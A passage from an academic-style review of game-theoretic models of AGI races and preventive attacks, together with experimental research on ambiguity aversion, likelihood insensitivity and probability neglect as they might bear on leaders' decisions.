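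Without a deal to stop the programme, the rival invests whenever it can. The observer therefore knows that the rival is trying and is unsure only how far it has got. Bas and Coe concentrate on the case in which the observer attacks at once on learning that the second stage has begun. Learning that the programme is still in the first stage reduces the estimated danger to zero. If no news arrives, the danger grows. After *i* periods without news, the probability that the programme is in its second stage is

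εS / (1 + εS), where S = α + α² + … + αⁱ and α = (1 − λ)/(1 − ε)

For example, if *ε* is 0.2 and *λ* is 0.1, the estimate rises to 18%, 32%, 43% and 52% over four periods. An observer who attacks at 50% strikes after the fourth, when there is still a 48% chance that the programme is in its first stage. The rival might also have surprised the observer with a finished weapon before then. An observer in this model postpones war until the rival seems close to success, then attacks without any new evidence of progress.

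Bas and Coe assume that the observer knows *ε* and *λ*, and that everyone learns immediately when the rival obtains a weapon. Neither assumption fits AGI well, because there are no completed AGI programmes from which to estimate *ε*, and a government might keep its success secret.

The model also assumes that leaders revise their estimates by Bayes's rule. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case in which leaders concluded from an adversary's firmness that their own chances of winning were lower than they had thought. Leaders did often revise their estimates of an adversary's resolve. His observation concerns beliefs about military strength in a crisis, so it does not show that leaders would ignore years of silence about a weapons programme, but it is a reason not to assume that they update by Bayes's rule.

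### Two models of the AGI race

Two recent models concern AGI directly, although neither allows a state to attack its rival. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. One will reach AGI first and gain *A*, while the other will gain a smaller amount, *B*. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability *x*, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The two countries have the same information and assess it in the same way.

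The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Each country then accelerates regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the left side is 20. When *c* is above 20, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate, because it incurs *c* either way.

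In a version with many rounds, restraint is harder to sustain when AGI may arrive soon. Suppose *c* is 10 and, in rounds when AGI does not arrive, a country earns 1 more from mutual restraint than from accelerating alone. If each country commits to one course until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable only while the chance of AGI in any round is below about 9%. Abraham and colleagues treat this chance as fixed and known, but forecasters disagree widely about it.

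Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. Two states decide when to deploy AGI, which will be safe with probability *π*. The first to deploy pays *I* and, if the AGI is safe, wins a prize worth *V*. If it is unsafe, both states lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Other state: −(1 − π)D

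The expected cost of catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, so a state prefers to deploy first whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*. Raising the cost of catastrophe, *D*, therefore doesn't deter it from deploying first. But deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If *I* is 10, *π* is 0.5 and *D* is 100, the region runs from 20 to 120. Doubling *D* raises the upper end to 220 and leaves the lower end at 20.

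The two models differ on deterrence because they rest on different assumptions about the rival. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries can hold back, and a large enough shared cost can sustain that restraint. In Tan's, the race is already under way, and a state that waits should expect its rival to deploy with the same chance of disaster. The shared cost therefore cancels out of the state's decision. It also cancels in Abraham and colleagues' model once a country expects its rival to accelerate. Whether fear of catastrophe restrains a leader thus depends on what that leader expects the rival to do.

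Tan also argues that better information could have opposite effects at different times. Reliable monitoring might show the leading state that its rival is far behind, allowing it to spend longer on safety. But a lagging state might rush out an unsafe system if monitoring showed that its rival was about to succeed.

If Tan's payoffs included the use of force, a larger *D* could strengthen the case for a preventive attack, even though it does not deter a race. This is an inference, not one of Tan's results. Suppose a state can attack and stop its rival for good at a known loss, and then refrains from deploying AGI itself. It avoids both the race and the catastrophe. With the numbers above, letting the rival deploy brings an expected loss of 50, so attacking is better than following if the loss from the attack is below 50. Doubling *D* raises this limit to 100.

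### Which models contain ambiguity?

| Model | Choices | Main unknown | Where the odds come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon | Accept demands or fight | Who would win a war | Both states know them |
| Debs and Monteiro | Arm or not; strike or not | Whether the rival is arming | The states' incentives |
| Jelnov and colleagues | Build, allow inspection, strike | Whether there is a bomb | Shared beliefs and incentives |
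| Bas and Coe | Invest or not; strike or not | How far the programme has got | Known rates of progress and detection |
| Abraham and colleagues | Baseline or accelerated development | Who reaches AGI first | Both countries know them |
| Tan | Deploy or wait | Whether AGI will be safe | Both states know them |
| Dam | Strike, collaborate or neither | Who else is present | The model allows any belief |

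All but the last of these models treat uncertainty as risk. In *Intelligence on Weapons*, a 2016 draft on a related game, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser describe the chance of the rival nearing a bomb as "commonly known". Tan mentions Knightian uncertainty only to argue that leaders who cannot assign odds to an existential disaster cannot safely dismiss it, and the equations still use a definite value for *π*.

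Game theory can sometimes supply a probability when the unknown is a rival's decision. In the hidden-arming example, an observer that finds nothing believes there is a 20% chance that the rival is arming. This figure is derived from the observer's payoffs, not measured. A certain loss of 20 from war is exactly as bad as a 20% chance of losing 100 to a successful programme. But the calculation works only if both sides know how much the observer would lose in each case. Experts disagree about how much power AGI would bring, so a leader who tried to derive the odds this way would have to use disputed payoffs.

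Dam's model comes closest to ambiguity proper, because the agent may hold any belief about who else is nearby. Let *m* be the extra survival time a course offers if no unseen party acts, *a* the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks, and *n* the number of later steps. The course is better whatever else the agent believes only if the chance that an unseen party acts is at most

m / (m + a(n − 1))

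Over two later steps, striking a known aggressor gives 2.63 expected steps of survival, and neither striking nor collaborating gives 1.91, so the limit is about 44%. If the agent knows its neighbour completely and assumes that no unseen party will help it, the limit for collaborating can approach 100%, but the limits for striking and for doing neither stay below 50%. The formula does not cover what an ambiguity-averse agent should do when beliefs disagree.

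### Removing the known prior

Applying the decision rules to these models gives some idea of how ambiguity would change the models. The results that follow are inferences and do not appear in the papers.

Suppose that in Fearon's model *δ* is 0.9, A's current chance of victory is 32%, war costs B 3, and A is trying to build AGI. Success would let A demand everything from the second period on, while failure would leave its military strength unchanged. If A gives B the whole first-period stake, peace is worth 4.42 − 3.42*q* to B, where *q* is A's chance of success. War is worth 3.8 to B, so B should attack if *q* is above about 18%.

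If B's advisers give estimates from 5 to 30%, a leader who uses the midpoint of 17.5% waits. A leader who uses the worst-case rule values waiting at about 3.4 and attacks. A leader who follows inertia, with waiting as the status quo, waits because the estimates fall on both sides of 18%. Now suppose the cost of attacking immediately is also ambiguous, anywhere from 2 to 4, while the cost of a later war remains 3. The worst-case value of attacking falls to 2.8, so the leader who uses that rule waits. The commitment problem gives B a reason to attack, but ambiguity can strengthen or weaken it.

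Waiting may not help either, because it reduces ambiguity only if it brings real evidence. In Bas and Coe's model, suppose one adviser thinks the chance of reaching the second stage is 20% per period and another thinks it is 5%, while both put *λ* at 0.1. After one silent period, their estimates that the programme is in its second stage are 18% and 5%. After four, the disagreement has widened to 52% and 15%. Suppose also that the leader's threshold for attacking is 50% under both views. Applying the worst-case rule afresh each period then means attacking after the fourth silent period. Under inertia, silence alone would never lead to an attack, because the second adviser's estimate never rises above about 47%.

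In the race modelled by Abraham and colleagues, doubt about the danger of AGI encourages restraint, but doubt about what the rival will do discourages it. In this example, *A*, *B* and *x* keep their earlier values, but *c* can be anywhere between 10 and 30. A country that is sure of its rival's restraint gets 60 from baseline development and at worst 50 from accelerating, so the worst-case rule favours restraint. If the country has no idea what its rival will do, it gets at worst 10 from baseline development and 30 from accelerating, so the same rule favours accelerating.

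A rival may also respond to the leader's attitude to ambiguity. Suppose that in the hidden-arming game the observer finds nothing, and plausible estimates of the probability that the rival is arming range from below 20% to above it. A leader who follows the worst-case rule always attacks. A rival that can predict this has no reason to arm, because it will be attacked either way, so the leader always attacks an unarmed state by mistake. A leader who follows inertia waits for proof, and a rival that can predict this will certainly arm, since its expected gain from doing so is 15.

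## Laboratory experiments on attitudes to ambiguity

The rival's best move in the hidden-arming game depends on how the leader handles ambiguity, so it matters which attitudes people have. Economists and psychologists have run hundreds of experiments since Ellsberg's, many with students, containers of coloured balls or chips, and small cash prizes. Participants often avoid bets with unknown odds when the alternative is a known, even chance of winning. This aversion tends to weaken or reverse when winning is less likely or when the bet can only lose money.

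### The fourfold pattern

Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Ambiguity attitudes*, reviewed the experimental literature, and later researchers summarise its findings as a fourfold pattern:

| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds or likely | Aversion | Seeking |
| Unlikely | Seeking | Aversion |

One explanation for this pattern is hope and fear. A person who will probably win may fear that the true odds are worse than they look, while a person with a slim chance can hope that they are better. With losses, someone who expects to lose can hope that the odds are better, while someone who expects to be safe may fear that they are worse. In *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) found all four attitudes outside urn experiments, in bets on stock indices.

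Earlier experiments had used different methods for gains and losses, and this might have produced the differences in results. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) therefore used one design for all 501 participants, each of whom faced only one kind of bet. Everyone received €20 and chose a personal colour before learning what it was for. They then chose between a bag with a known share of winning or losing chips and a bag of 100 chips in an unknown mixture of two or ten colours. Their own colour decided the outcome in the second bag, so the experimenters could not have rigged it against them.

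A second task measured the strength of participants' attitudes to ambiguity. Participants compared the unknown bag with a series of known ones to establish their matching probability, the known probability they considered just as good as the unknown bag. In the four treatments below, between 63% and 78% of participants had matching probabilities consistent with neutrality. The table shows how many chose the unknown bag in the first task.

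| Bet | All participants | Those not near neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% of 72 | 15% of 26 |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% of 73 | 65% of 17 |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% of 71 | 71% of 21 |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% of 73 | 28% of 25 |

Participants as a whole were averse to ambiguity only for the even chance of a gain, and the aversion was mild. The median participant treated the unknown bag as equivalent to a known 48% chance. The full fourfold pattern appears only in the right-hand column, which is based on small groups.

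The last row matters most for AGI, because many leaders might see a rival's programme as a small chance of a terrible loss. Most participants preferred unknown odds of an unlikely loss, contrary to the pattern, but most of those with a clear attitude (right-hand column) avoided them. The right-hand column may be the better guide to strong attitudes, because people who are nearly indifferent can choose either bag for trivial reasons, but it describes only a third of the participants. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018) conclude in the published version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, that neutrality or ambiguity seeking predominates when choices involve losses or low probabilities.

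Bets that could win or lose €10 gave less consistent results. At even odds, 34% of participants chose the unknown bag. When the chance of losing was 90%, 67% chose it. This was the only result for mixed bets that held in both tasks and both groups.

Some evidence also comes from everyday losses. In a 2021 study of speeding, the criminologists Timothy Barnum and Daniel Nagin asked people how likely they were to be caught and how confident they were in that estimate. Greater ambiguity deterred speeding among people who put the chance below about 18% but made those who put it higher more willing to speed, as the fourfold pattern predicts for losses.

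### Likelihood insensitivity

Likelihood insensitivity could explain much of the fourfold pattern. It is the tendency to treat different probabilities too much alike, as if all lay near the middle of the scale. This makes unlikely gains look better than they are and likely gains look worse, while unlikely losses look worse and likely losses look better. All four attitudes follow even if the person has no general dislike of ambiguity. However, insensitivity cannot explain Ellsberg's result, because an even chance is already in the middle of the scale.

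With an urn, experimenters can assume that participants consider every colour equally likely. They cannot make such an assumption about natural events such as a rise in share prices, so someone who refuses to bet on one may simply think it improbable. In 2018 Baillon, Huang, Selim and Wakker published a method that removes this difficulty. The experimenter divides the possible outcomes into three events and finds a person's matching probability for each event and each pair. Whatever the person believes, the probabilities of the three events must add up to 1. Each event belongs to two pairs, so the probabilities of the pairs must add up to 2.

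Let *mₛ* be the average matching probability for single events and *m_c* the average for pairs. A person who is neutral towards ambiguity has an *mₛ* of one third and an *m_c* of two thirds. Two indexes measure departures from this:

Insensitivity: a = 1 − 3(m_c − mₛ)

Aversion: b = 1 − m_c − mₛ

The first is 0 for someone who responds fully to differences in likelihood and 1 for someone who treats all the events alike. The second is positive for ambiguity aversion and negative for ambiguity seeking.

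Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, used a version of this method with 2,177 Dutch adults, who answered in up to six waves between 2018 and 2021. The questions were about how much €1,000 invested in the Amsterdam stock index would be worth after six months, and the prize was €20. Average matching probabilities were 36% for a value above €1,100, 36% for one below €950 and 56% for anything in between. These add up to 128%, and those for pairs of these outcomes add up to 150%. The averages imply an insensitivity of 0.78 and an aversion of only 0.07.

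Some of that insensitivity comes from careless answers, because random answers also make all events look alike. A statistical model that allows for errors lowers the average insensitivity to 0.58. Even so, a person with the median estimates would treat an event they consider 25% likely as if it had a known chance of 37%, and a 75% likely event as if its chance were 57%.

People's attitudes also differed greatly. Von Gaudecker and colleagues sorted people into four groups: 30% were near neutral, 27% ambiguity averse, 23% ambiguity seeking and 20% too erratic to classify. The near-neutral group had the most education and the best numerical skills, though experiments have also found ambiguity aversion among policymakers and actuaries. After correction for measurement error, attitudes in the first three waves predicted those in the last three almost one for one. Ambiguity aversion also carried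 over fully from share prices to winter temperatures, but insensitivity to likelihood did so only in part. A leader's earlier decisions on other subjects might therefore reveal a dislike of ambiguity, but their sensitivity to likelihood may depend more on the subject.

*Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity* (Henkel, 2022) suggests why. Henkel asked 126 people, nearly all students, to bet on temperature changes either four days or eight weeks ahead. He also asked for their best estimate of each probability and the range around it that they considered plausible. The longer wait widened the average range from 27 to 45 percentage points. Likelihood insensitivity rose from 0.46 to 0.66 in one set of questions and from 0.51 to 0.67 in the other. People whose ranges widened most also showed the largest increases in insensitivity.

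Aversion hardly changed, and participants were slightly ambiguity seeking for both near and distant events. Similarly, Henkel reports that Baillon, Huang, Selim and Wakker found that time pressure increased insensitivity but not aversion. If leaders react in the same way, a distant AGI programme or a hurried crisis would make them worse at telling likely dangers from unlikely ones, but not necessarily more cautious.

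### Unlikely catastrophe and likely decline

The following calculations extrapolate from small bets to decisions about war. Suppose a leader has an insensitivity of 0.6, close to the Dutch median, and no general aversion to ambiguity. The leader then treats an ambiguous event with estimated probability *p* as if its known probability were

w(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Researchers often approximate with a straight line of this kind, but it is least reliable near 0 and 1. The calculations also assume that the line applies to losses, although the Dutch respondents could only win.

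In case A from the discussion of decision rules, attacking brings a certain loss of 20, and waiting brings a loss of 100 if the rival gains a decisive advantage. If the leader estimates the chance of that at 5%, the expected loss from waiting is 5. But the leader acts as if the chance were 32%, so the expected loss seems to be 32, and the leader attacks. Reassuring intelligence has little effect. Lowering the estimate from 35% to 5% reduces the apparent loss from waiting only from 44 to 32.

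In case B, an attack leads to a loss of 200 if the war escalates. The midpoints of the advisers' estimates are a 10% chance of escalation and a 20% chance that the rival succeeds. The leader treats these as 34% and 38%, so the expected loss seems to be 68 from attacking and 38 from waiting, and the leader waits. An ambiguity-averse leader would make the same choices in both cases, so an observer could easily mistake poor discrimination between probabilities for a dislike of ambiguity.

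Now suppose a leader believes that decline is already likely. The rival has about an 80% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and an attack would bring a certain loss of 70. The expected loss from waiting is 80, so the leader should attack to minimize expected loss. But the leader treats the 80% chance as 62% and waits, hoping that the danger is smaller than it appears.

The same hope can lead to war when the attack is the ambiguous option. Suppose decline is a certain loss of 80, and an attack has about an 85% chance of ending in a loss of 100. The leader should accept decline, because the expected loss from attacking is about 85. But the leader treats the 85% chance as 64%, expects to lose only 64 by attacking, and so attacks. Ambiguity seeking for likely losses can therefore produce either patience or a desperate war.

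The experiments support this account of likely decline somewhat better than the account of unlikely catastrophe. Kocher and colleagues' participants clearly preferred unknown odds when they had a 90% chance of losing money and a 10% chance of winning some. When the only danger was an unlikely loss, the sample as a whole did not show the aversion to unknown odds that would push a leader towards attack in case A.

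### Competence, comparison and judgement by others

The same person may avoid one ambiguous bet and welcome another. In 1991 Chip Heath and Amos Tversky reported that people like to bet on their own judgement in subjects they feel they know. People who knew about politics but not football preferred political bets to lotteries that they considered equally likely to win, and preferred the lotteries to bets on football. Football experts preferred football bets to the lotteries, and the lotteries to political bets. The lotteries had the clearest odds, so a general dislike of ambiguity cannot explain either group's choices. *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored* (Li, Müller and colleagues, 2018) cites a similar result in which basketball fans sought ambiguity about basketball but avoided it in most other settings.

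A leader can feel competent without being well informed. One with a military background might be comfortable with uncertain estimates of an air campaign but uncomfortable with equally uncertain estimates of AI progress, and so find attacking more attractive than waiting. A leader who trusts their own understanding of AI might find waiting more attractive.

Ambiguity aversion also depends on comparison. Craig Fox and Tversky found in 1995 that people valued a bet on a known urn well above one on an unknown urn when they priced both together. When separate groups priced one urn each, the difference shrank or disappeared. They argued that people avoid ambiguity when something reminds them how little they know, such as a clearer alternative or a better-informed person. On this account, a briefing that sets a strike whose risks are well understood beside a vague forecast of AGI could create an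 aversion to waiting that the forecast alone would not. But side-by-side comparison does not always produce strong aversion. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the known odds at which people became indifferent between known and unknown bets. The rule that treats the unknown colours as equally likely predicted choices better than rival rules did, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect.

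People may also avoid ambiguous bets because a loss would make them look foolish. Shawn Curley, Frank Yates and Richard Abrams found in 1986 that aversion increased when other people would be watching. Stefan Trautmann, Ferdinand Vieider and Peter Wakker tested this explanation in 2008 with two DVDs as prizes. When participants kept their preferred film private, nobody else could tell whether they had won or lost, and the aversion disappeared. It appeared as usual when they had revealed their preference.

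Leaders seldom have such privacy. But critics can blame them for doing nothing as well as for attacking, and which choice looks harder to defend depends on the audience. A leader who expects an inquiry into a missed threat might think attacking is safer for their reputation.

Chen's *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* examines whether people avoid ambiguous bets because they suspect that someone else knows more. In a typical Ellsberg experiment, another person knows what the urn contains. When Chen removed this information gap but kept the ambiguity, participants preferred the ambiguous bet. The result supports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that people carry over a habit from dealing with informed opponents.

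These effects are less settled than the individual experiments suggest. Trautmann and van de Kuilen reviewed research on what strengthens or weakens attitudes to ambiguity and on the psychological mechanisms behind those attitudes, and found mixed results.

### Does ambiguity make people defer a choice?

Most of these experiments cannot show whether ambiguity causes delay, because participants had to choose one bet or the other. To test the prediction that leaders will postpone action, an experiment must let people do nothing or wait for information.

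In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to make hypothetical decisions about vaccinating a child. The vaccine could prevent a deadly disease but could occasionally kill. Many people were reluctant to vaccinate even when the vaccine was much less dangerous than the disease. They became more reluctant on learning that deaths from the vaccine fell within a particular risk group, although the overall death rate was unchanged and no test could show whether the child belonged to the group. Learning that deaths from the disease fell within a risk group did not change their reluctance.

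Missing information about the harm from acting made people less willing to act, but missing information about the harm from inaction did not make them more willing. If leaders share this tendency, uncertainty about escalation would discourage a preventive attack more than uncertainty about a rival's AGI would encourage one. Such a leader might wait even in case A. But vaccination involves a parent's responsibility for a child, and many people feel that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A leader may feel as responsible for an attack they failed to stop as for harm they caused by acting.

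People also wait for information they do not need. In a 1992 experiment, Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine a cheap holiday offer that was about to expire. Some were told that they had passed an exam and others that they had failed. In both groups, more than half would buy the holiday and about 30% would pay $5 to keep the offer open for two days. Among students who would not learn their result until the day after the offer expired, 61% would pay the $5. The result would probably not have changed the decision of many of them, since most students who knew it bought the holiday whether they had passed or failed.

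This is the opposite of the behaviour that troubled Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whose worst-case bettor refuses free information. The exam experiment tested uncertainty in general and did not compare known with unknown odds. Its participants could also get an answer within two days for $5. It therefore supports the idea that leaders will delay when a decisive report is due soon, but it is weak evidence about an AGI race, where there may be no report that settles the question and delay may let the rival succeed.

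### Problems of measurement

To save money and discourage careless answers, experimenters often ask many questions and pay for one chosen at random. This can hide ambiguity aversion. If one question offers a bet on red, another offers a bet on blue, and a coin toss decides which one counts, a subject who chooses the unknown urn both times is hedging, just as they would by tossing a coin to pick a colour.

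Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested how much paying for one randomly chosen question affects measured ambiguity aversion, using 434 participants. A winning bet paid €10 from a bag with a known mix of colours and €10.20 from a bag with an unknown mix, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a smaller prize to avoid ambiguity. When participants answered a single question, 50% did so. When they answered two or six questions and were paid for one at random, only 25 to 29% did so for both colours. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants used the random payment as a hedge.

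That figure may be too high, because people in the single-question group counted as averse if they chose the known bag once, while those in the other groups had to choose it for both colours. On the red question alone, 87 of the 174 people who answered two questions chose the known bag, the same 50% as in the single-question group. A follow-up with 215 people, which the pandemic ended early, found a smaller drop of 11 percentage points that was only weakly significant.

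Hedging of this kind is unlikely to explain the many neutral participants in Kocher and colleagues' experiment, since each had only one colour to bet on. It could more easily have affected the Dutch survey, which asked about both events and their opposites. Von Gaudecker and colleagues selected the question that would count before respondents answered, partly to discourage hedging, and found no sign of much hedging in their data. But Baillon and colleagues found that selecting the question first did not restore the level of aversion seen with a single question.

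Some apparent ambiguity aversion may also come from difficulty with compound lotteries, in which one chance event determines the odds of another. For example, the number of red balls in a 100-ball urn might be drawn from a hat, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. The chance of red is exactly 50%, so there is no ambiguity, yet many people avoid this urn too. Yoram Halevy reported in 2007 that attitudes to such lotteries and to ambiguity were closely associated. The resemblance may extend to the fourfold pattern, since Kocher and colleagues note a similar pattern in other researchers' work on compound lotteries. If a leader's unease comes from the complexity of a chain of probabilities, an adviser could reduce it by calculating the overall probability, but not if the probabilities themselves were in dispute.

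Answers are also noisy. In any one wave of the Dutch survey, 55% of respondents at least once valued a bet on a narrow event above a bet on a broader event that included it. Results for groups are therefore more reliable than classifications of individuals based on a few questions.

Urn experiments may exaggerate ambiguity aversion. Li and colleagues found that people's attitudes were closer to neutral for natural uncertainties, such as which district a child from India came from, than for urns. Attitudes to ambiguity are also only modestly linked to real decisions. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, in *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, found that more insensitive people were less likely to own shares or a private business. In the Dutch survey, ambiguity-averse people were about 8 percentage points less likely than near-neutral people to own risky assets, after allowing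 for wealth, risk aversion and other differences.

The stakes in all these experiments are tiny compared with those in war. Li and colleagues provide some reassurance, because attitudes in their experiment depended on the source of the uncertainty and not on whether the outcome was money, waiting time or length of life. But they studied only gains. Researchers who study losses usually have to keep them small, and Kocher and colleagues' participants could lose no more on a bet than the €20 they had received at the start.

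## Experiments on vivid outcomes and neglected probabilities

Experiments with small cash losses may miss how people respond to odds when they are afraid, because losing €20 frightens almost nobody. Psychologists have studied fear using electric shocks, descriptions of cancer and other outcomes that are easy to picture. Their results are the main evidence that people's response to a frightening outcome barely varies with its probability, which is the mechanism behind worst-case action. Sunstein (2002) named this tendency in *Probability Neglect*. He accepts that large differences in probability often affect what people do, but argues that they matter far less than standard theory predicts when strong emotions are involved.

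### Shocks, smells and cancer

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. Others imagined a chance of losing $20. Each person considered one probability and stated the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Sunstein reports the median answers:

| Chance of the bad outcome | Losing $20 | Electric shock |
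|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the near-certain cash loss as the unlikely one, but less than 1.5 times as much to avoid the near-certain shock as the unlikely one. Similarly, students were less sensitive to the odds of winning a $500 coupon towards a dream trip to Paris and Rome than to the odds of winning $500 off their tuition fees.

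Fear may not explain the whole contrast, because people can multiply $20 by 1% but have no price to multiply for a shock. *Money does not stink* partly addressed this problem in a later experiment. Participants faced real gambles with unpleasant odours and with money, and the cash losses matched what they would pay to avoid each smell. They were still less sensitive to probabilities when gambling with odours. A less direct check comes from a replication of Hsee and Rottenstreich's 2004 paper, *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, which studied sensitivity to amounts instead of probabilities. FORRT's replication register records a 2021 repeat of one of the paper's studies as mixed, because the predicted effect appeared but was about half its original size, which was already small.

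Sunstein ran his own experiment with 83 law students, who stated how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some considered a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and others a risk of 1 in 100,000. With a plain description, the average was $71 at the lower risk and $194 at the higher. With a gruesome description of the cancer, it was $133 and $241. The proportional increase was smaller in the gruesome version, as he had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study more clearly supports a general insensitivity to small probabilities, since a tenfold increase in risk only about doubled what students would pay overall.

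### Why fear does not follow the odds

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) explains the pattern through mental images. Someone who imagines winning a lottery pictures much the same scene whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. The feelings this image produces therefore depend more on the size of the prize than on the odds.

Measurements of people waiting for electric shocks support this explanation. Stronger shocks produced larger changes in heart rate and skin conductance, but the stated probability made no difference unless it was zero. Fear seems to depend much more on whether something could happen than on how likely it is.

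Choices do not always follow these feelings. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which the prices people offered for risky investments varied with the probabilities of gain and loss, but their reported worry varied much less. A leader might worry equally about a 5% and a 35% chance of a rival's success and still decide differently in the two cases. Fear also grows as an event approaches. People who expected a shock in 12 minutes had lower heart rates than those who expected it in three or six minutes. If leaders react similarly, they may feel little alarm about AGI that seems decades away, even when they think it likely.

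### Terrorism insurance and availability

Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, asked people about hypothetical insurance purchases, including $100,000 of life insurance for a flight to London. Johnson (2004) reports in *Rediscovering Risk* that people would pay an average of $14.12 for cover against terrorism but only $12.13 for cover against every cause of death. The second policy also covers terrorism, so no consistent set of probabilities can justify paying less for it.

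Loewenstein and colleagues attribute the difference to the frightening images that terrorism evokes. Johnson attributes it to availability, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. These explanations differ because, as Sunstein points out, availability changes people's estimate of a probability, whereas probability neglect makes the estimate matter less.

The flight insurance figures cannot separate the two explanations, but another result from the same research favours availability. People would pay $89.10 for insurance against hospital stays caused by disease and $69.55 for stays caused by accidents, but only $41.53 for insurance that covered stays for any reason. Disease is less sensational than terrorism, yet the gap was much larger than for flight insurance. Naming a cause may have been enough to bring examples to mind.

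Evidence from flood insurance suggests that availability is not the only influence. People who have been through a flood, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance. Loewenstein and colleagues note that this holds even after researchers control for how likely people think another flood is.

A better forecast from advisers could lower a leader's estimate of the danger if a vivid scenario has raised it, but would change little if the leader is neglecting probability. Talking about the odds can even backfire. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing an unlikely risk increased people's concern even though most of the discussion was reassuring.

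### Why people ignore rare dangers

Neglecting probability can also lead to inaction. In insurance experiments, many people treat a risk below some threshold as zero and will pay little or nothing for cover, but will pay far more than the expected loss once the risk is above the threshold. Sunstein describes risks as moving from "off-screen" to "on-screen", sometimes after only a small change in likelihood. Companies can do the same. *High Stakes Decision Making* gives the example of the chemical industry before the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, when firms thought such an accident too unlikely to deserve attention.

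How people learn about a rare event also affects how much weight they give it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 Israeli students to choose between pairs of gambles with small real payoffs. Half read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half learned about them by pressing buttons on a screen, with each press drawing one outcome, until they felt ready to choose. Across six problems, the share of students choosing a given option differed between the two groups by an average of 36 percentage points.

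The problem closest to a preventive attack offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was chosen by 36% of the people who read the odds and 72% of those who learned them from experience. Of the 25 people in the second group, 12 had encountered the large loss less than 10% of the time, and all 12 gambled, compared with six of the other 13.

Small samples explain much of this. The typical participant drew only 15 outcomes per problem, and a rare event often doesn't appear in so few draws. Recent draws also influenced choices more than earlier ones. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that the only problem is that people see rare events too seldom, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people also give too little weight to the rare events they do see.

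Either explanation could make an experienced official complacent. A disaster with a 2% chance of occurring each year is more likely than not to never occur during a 30-year career. But the parallel with AGI is imperfect, because no leader has seen an AGI race end. Leaders learn about the danger mainly from descriptions, and participants in the experiment who read the odds chose as if they gave rare events too much weight.

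### The limits of vividness

Research on persuasion gives little reason to expect that an adviser could reliably change a leader's mind just by describing a frightening scenario vividly. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson concluded in a 1982 review that the effect of vividness in laboratory studies was "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, likewise found that vividness often had no effect, and that it could strengthen or weaken a message. In 1988 Rebecca Collins, Taylor and colleagues reported that people judged vivid messages more persuasive even though the messages did not change their attitudes more.

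A later meta-analysis, Blondé and Girandola's *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (2016), was more favourable. It combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found standardised effects of 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions. An effect of 0.31 means that a random person who received the vivid message would have a more favourable attitude than a random person who received the dull one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness made no difference. These estimates may be too high, because Blondé and Girandola left out non-significant results that lacked the necessary statistics and compared only the highest and lowest levels of vividness when an experiment had several.

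Fear can also make people avoid information. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening version cut down on smoking but were less willing to have a chest X-ray. A leader frightened by a rival's progress might similarly take precautions but be reluctant to hear a full assessment.

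### Probability neglect and ambiguity aversion

Ambiguity aversion requires unknown or disputed odds, but probability neglect does not. Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants knew the exact chance of a shock, so their answers are not evidence of attitudes to ambiguity. The two tendencies can still lead to the same decision. The participants would pay 70% as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as to avoid a 99% chance. If a leader in case A, where attacking brings a certain loss of 20, feared a rival's decisive advantage in the same way, the leader would accept a loss of about 70 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 100, and so would attack. This is close to the "one percent doctrine" of treating a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty. A leader using the worst-case rule would also attack, but only because some plausible estimate of the rival's chances was above 20%.

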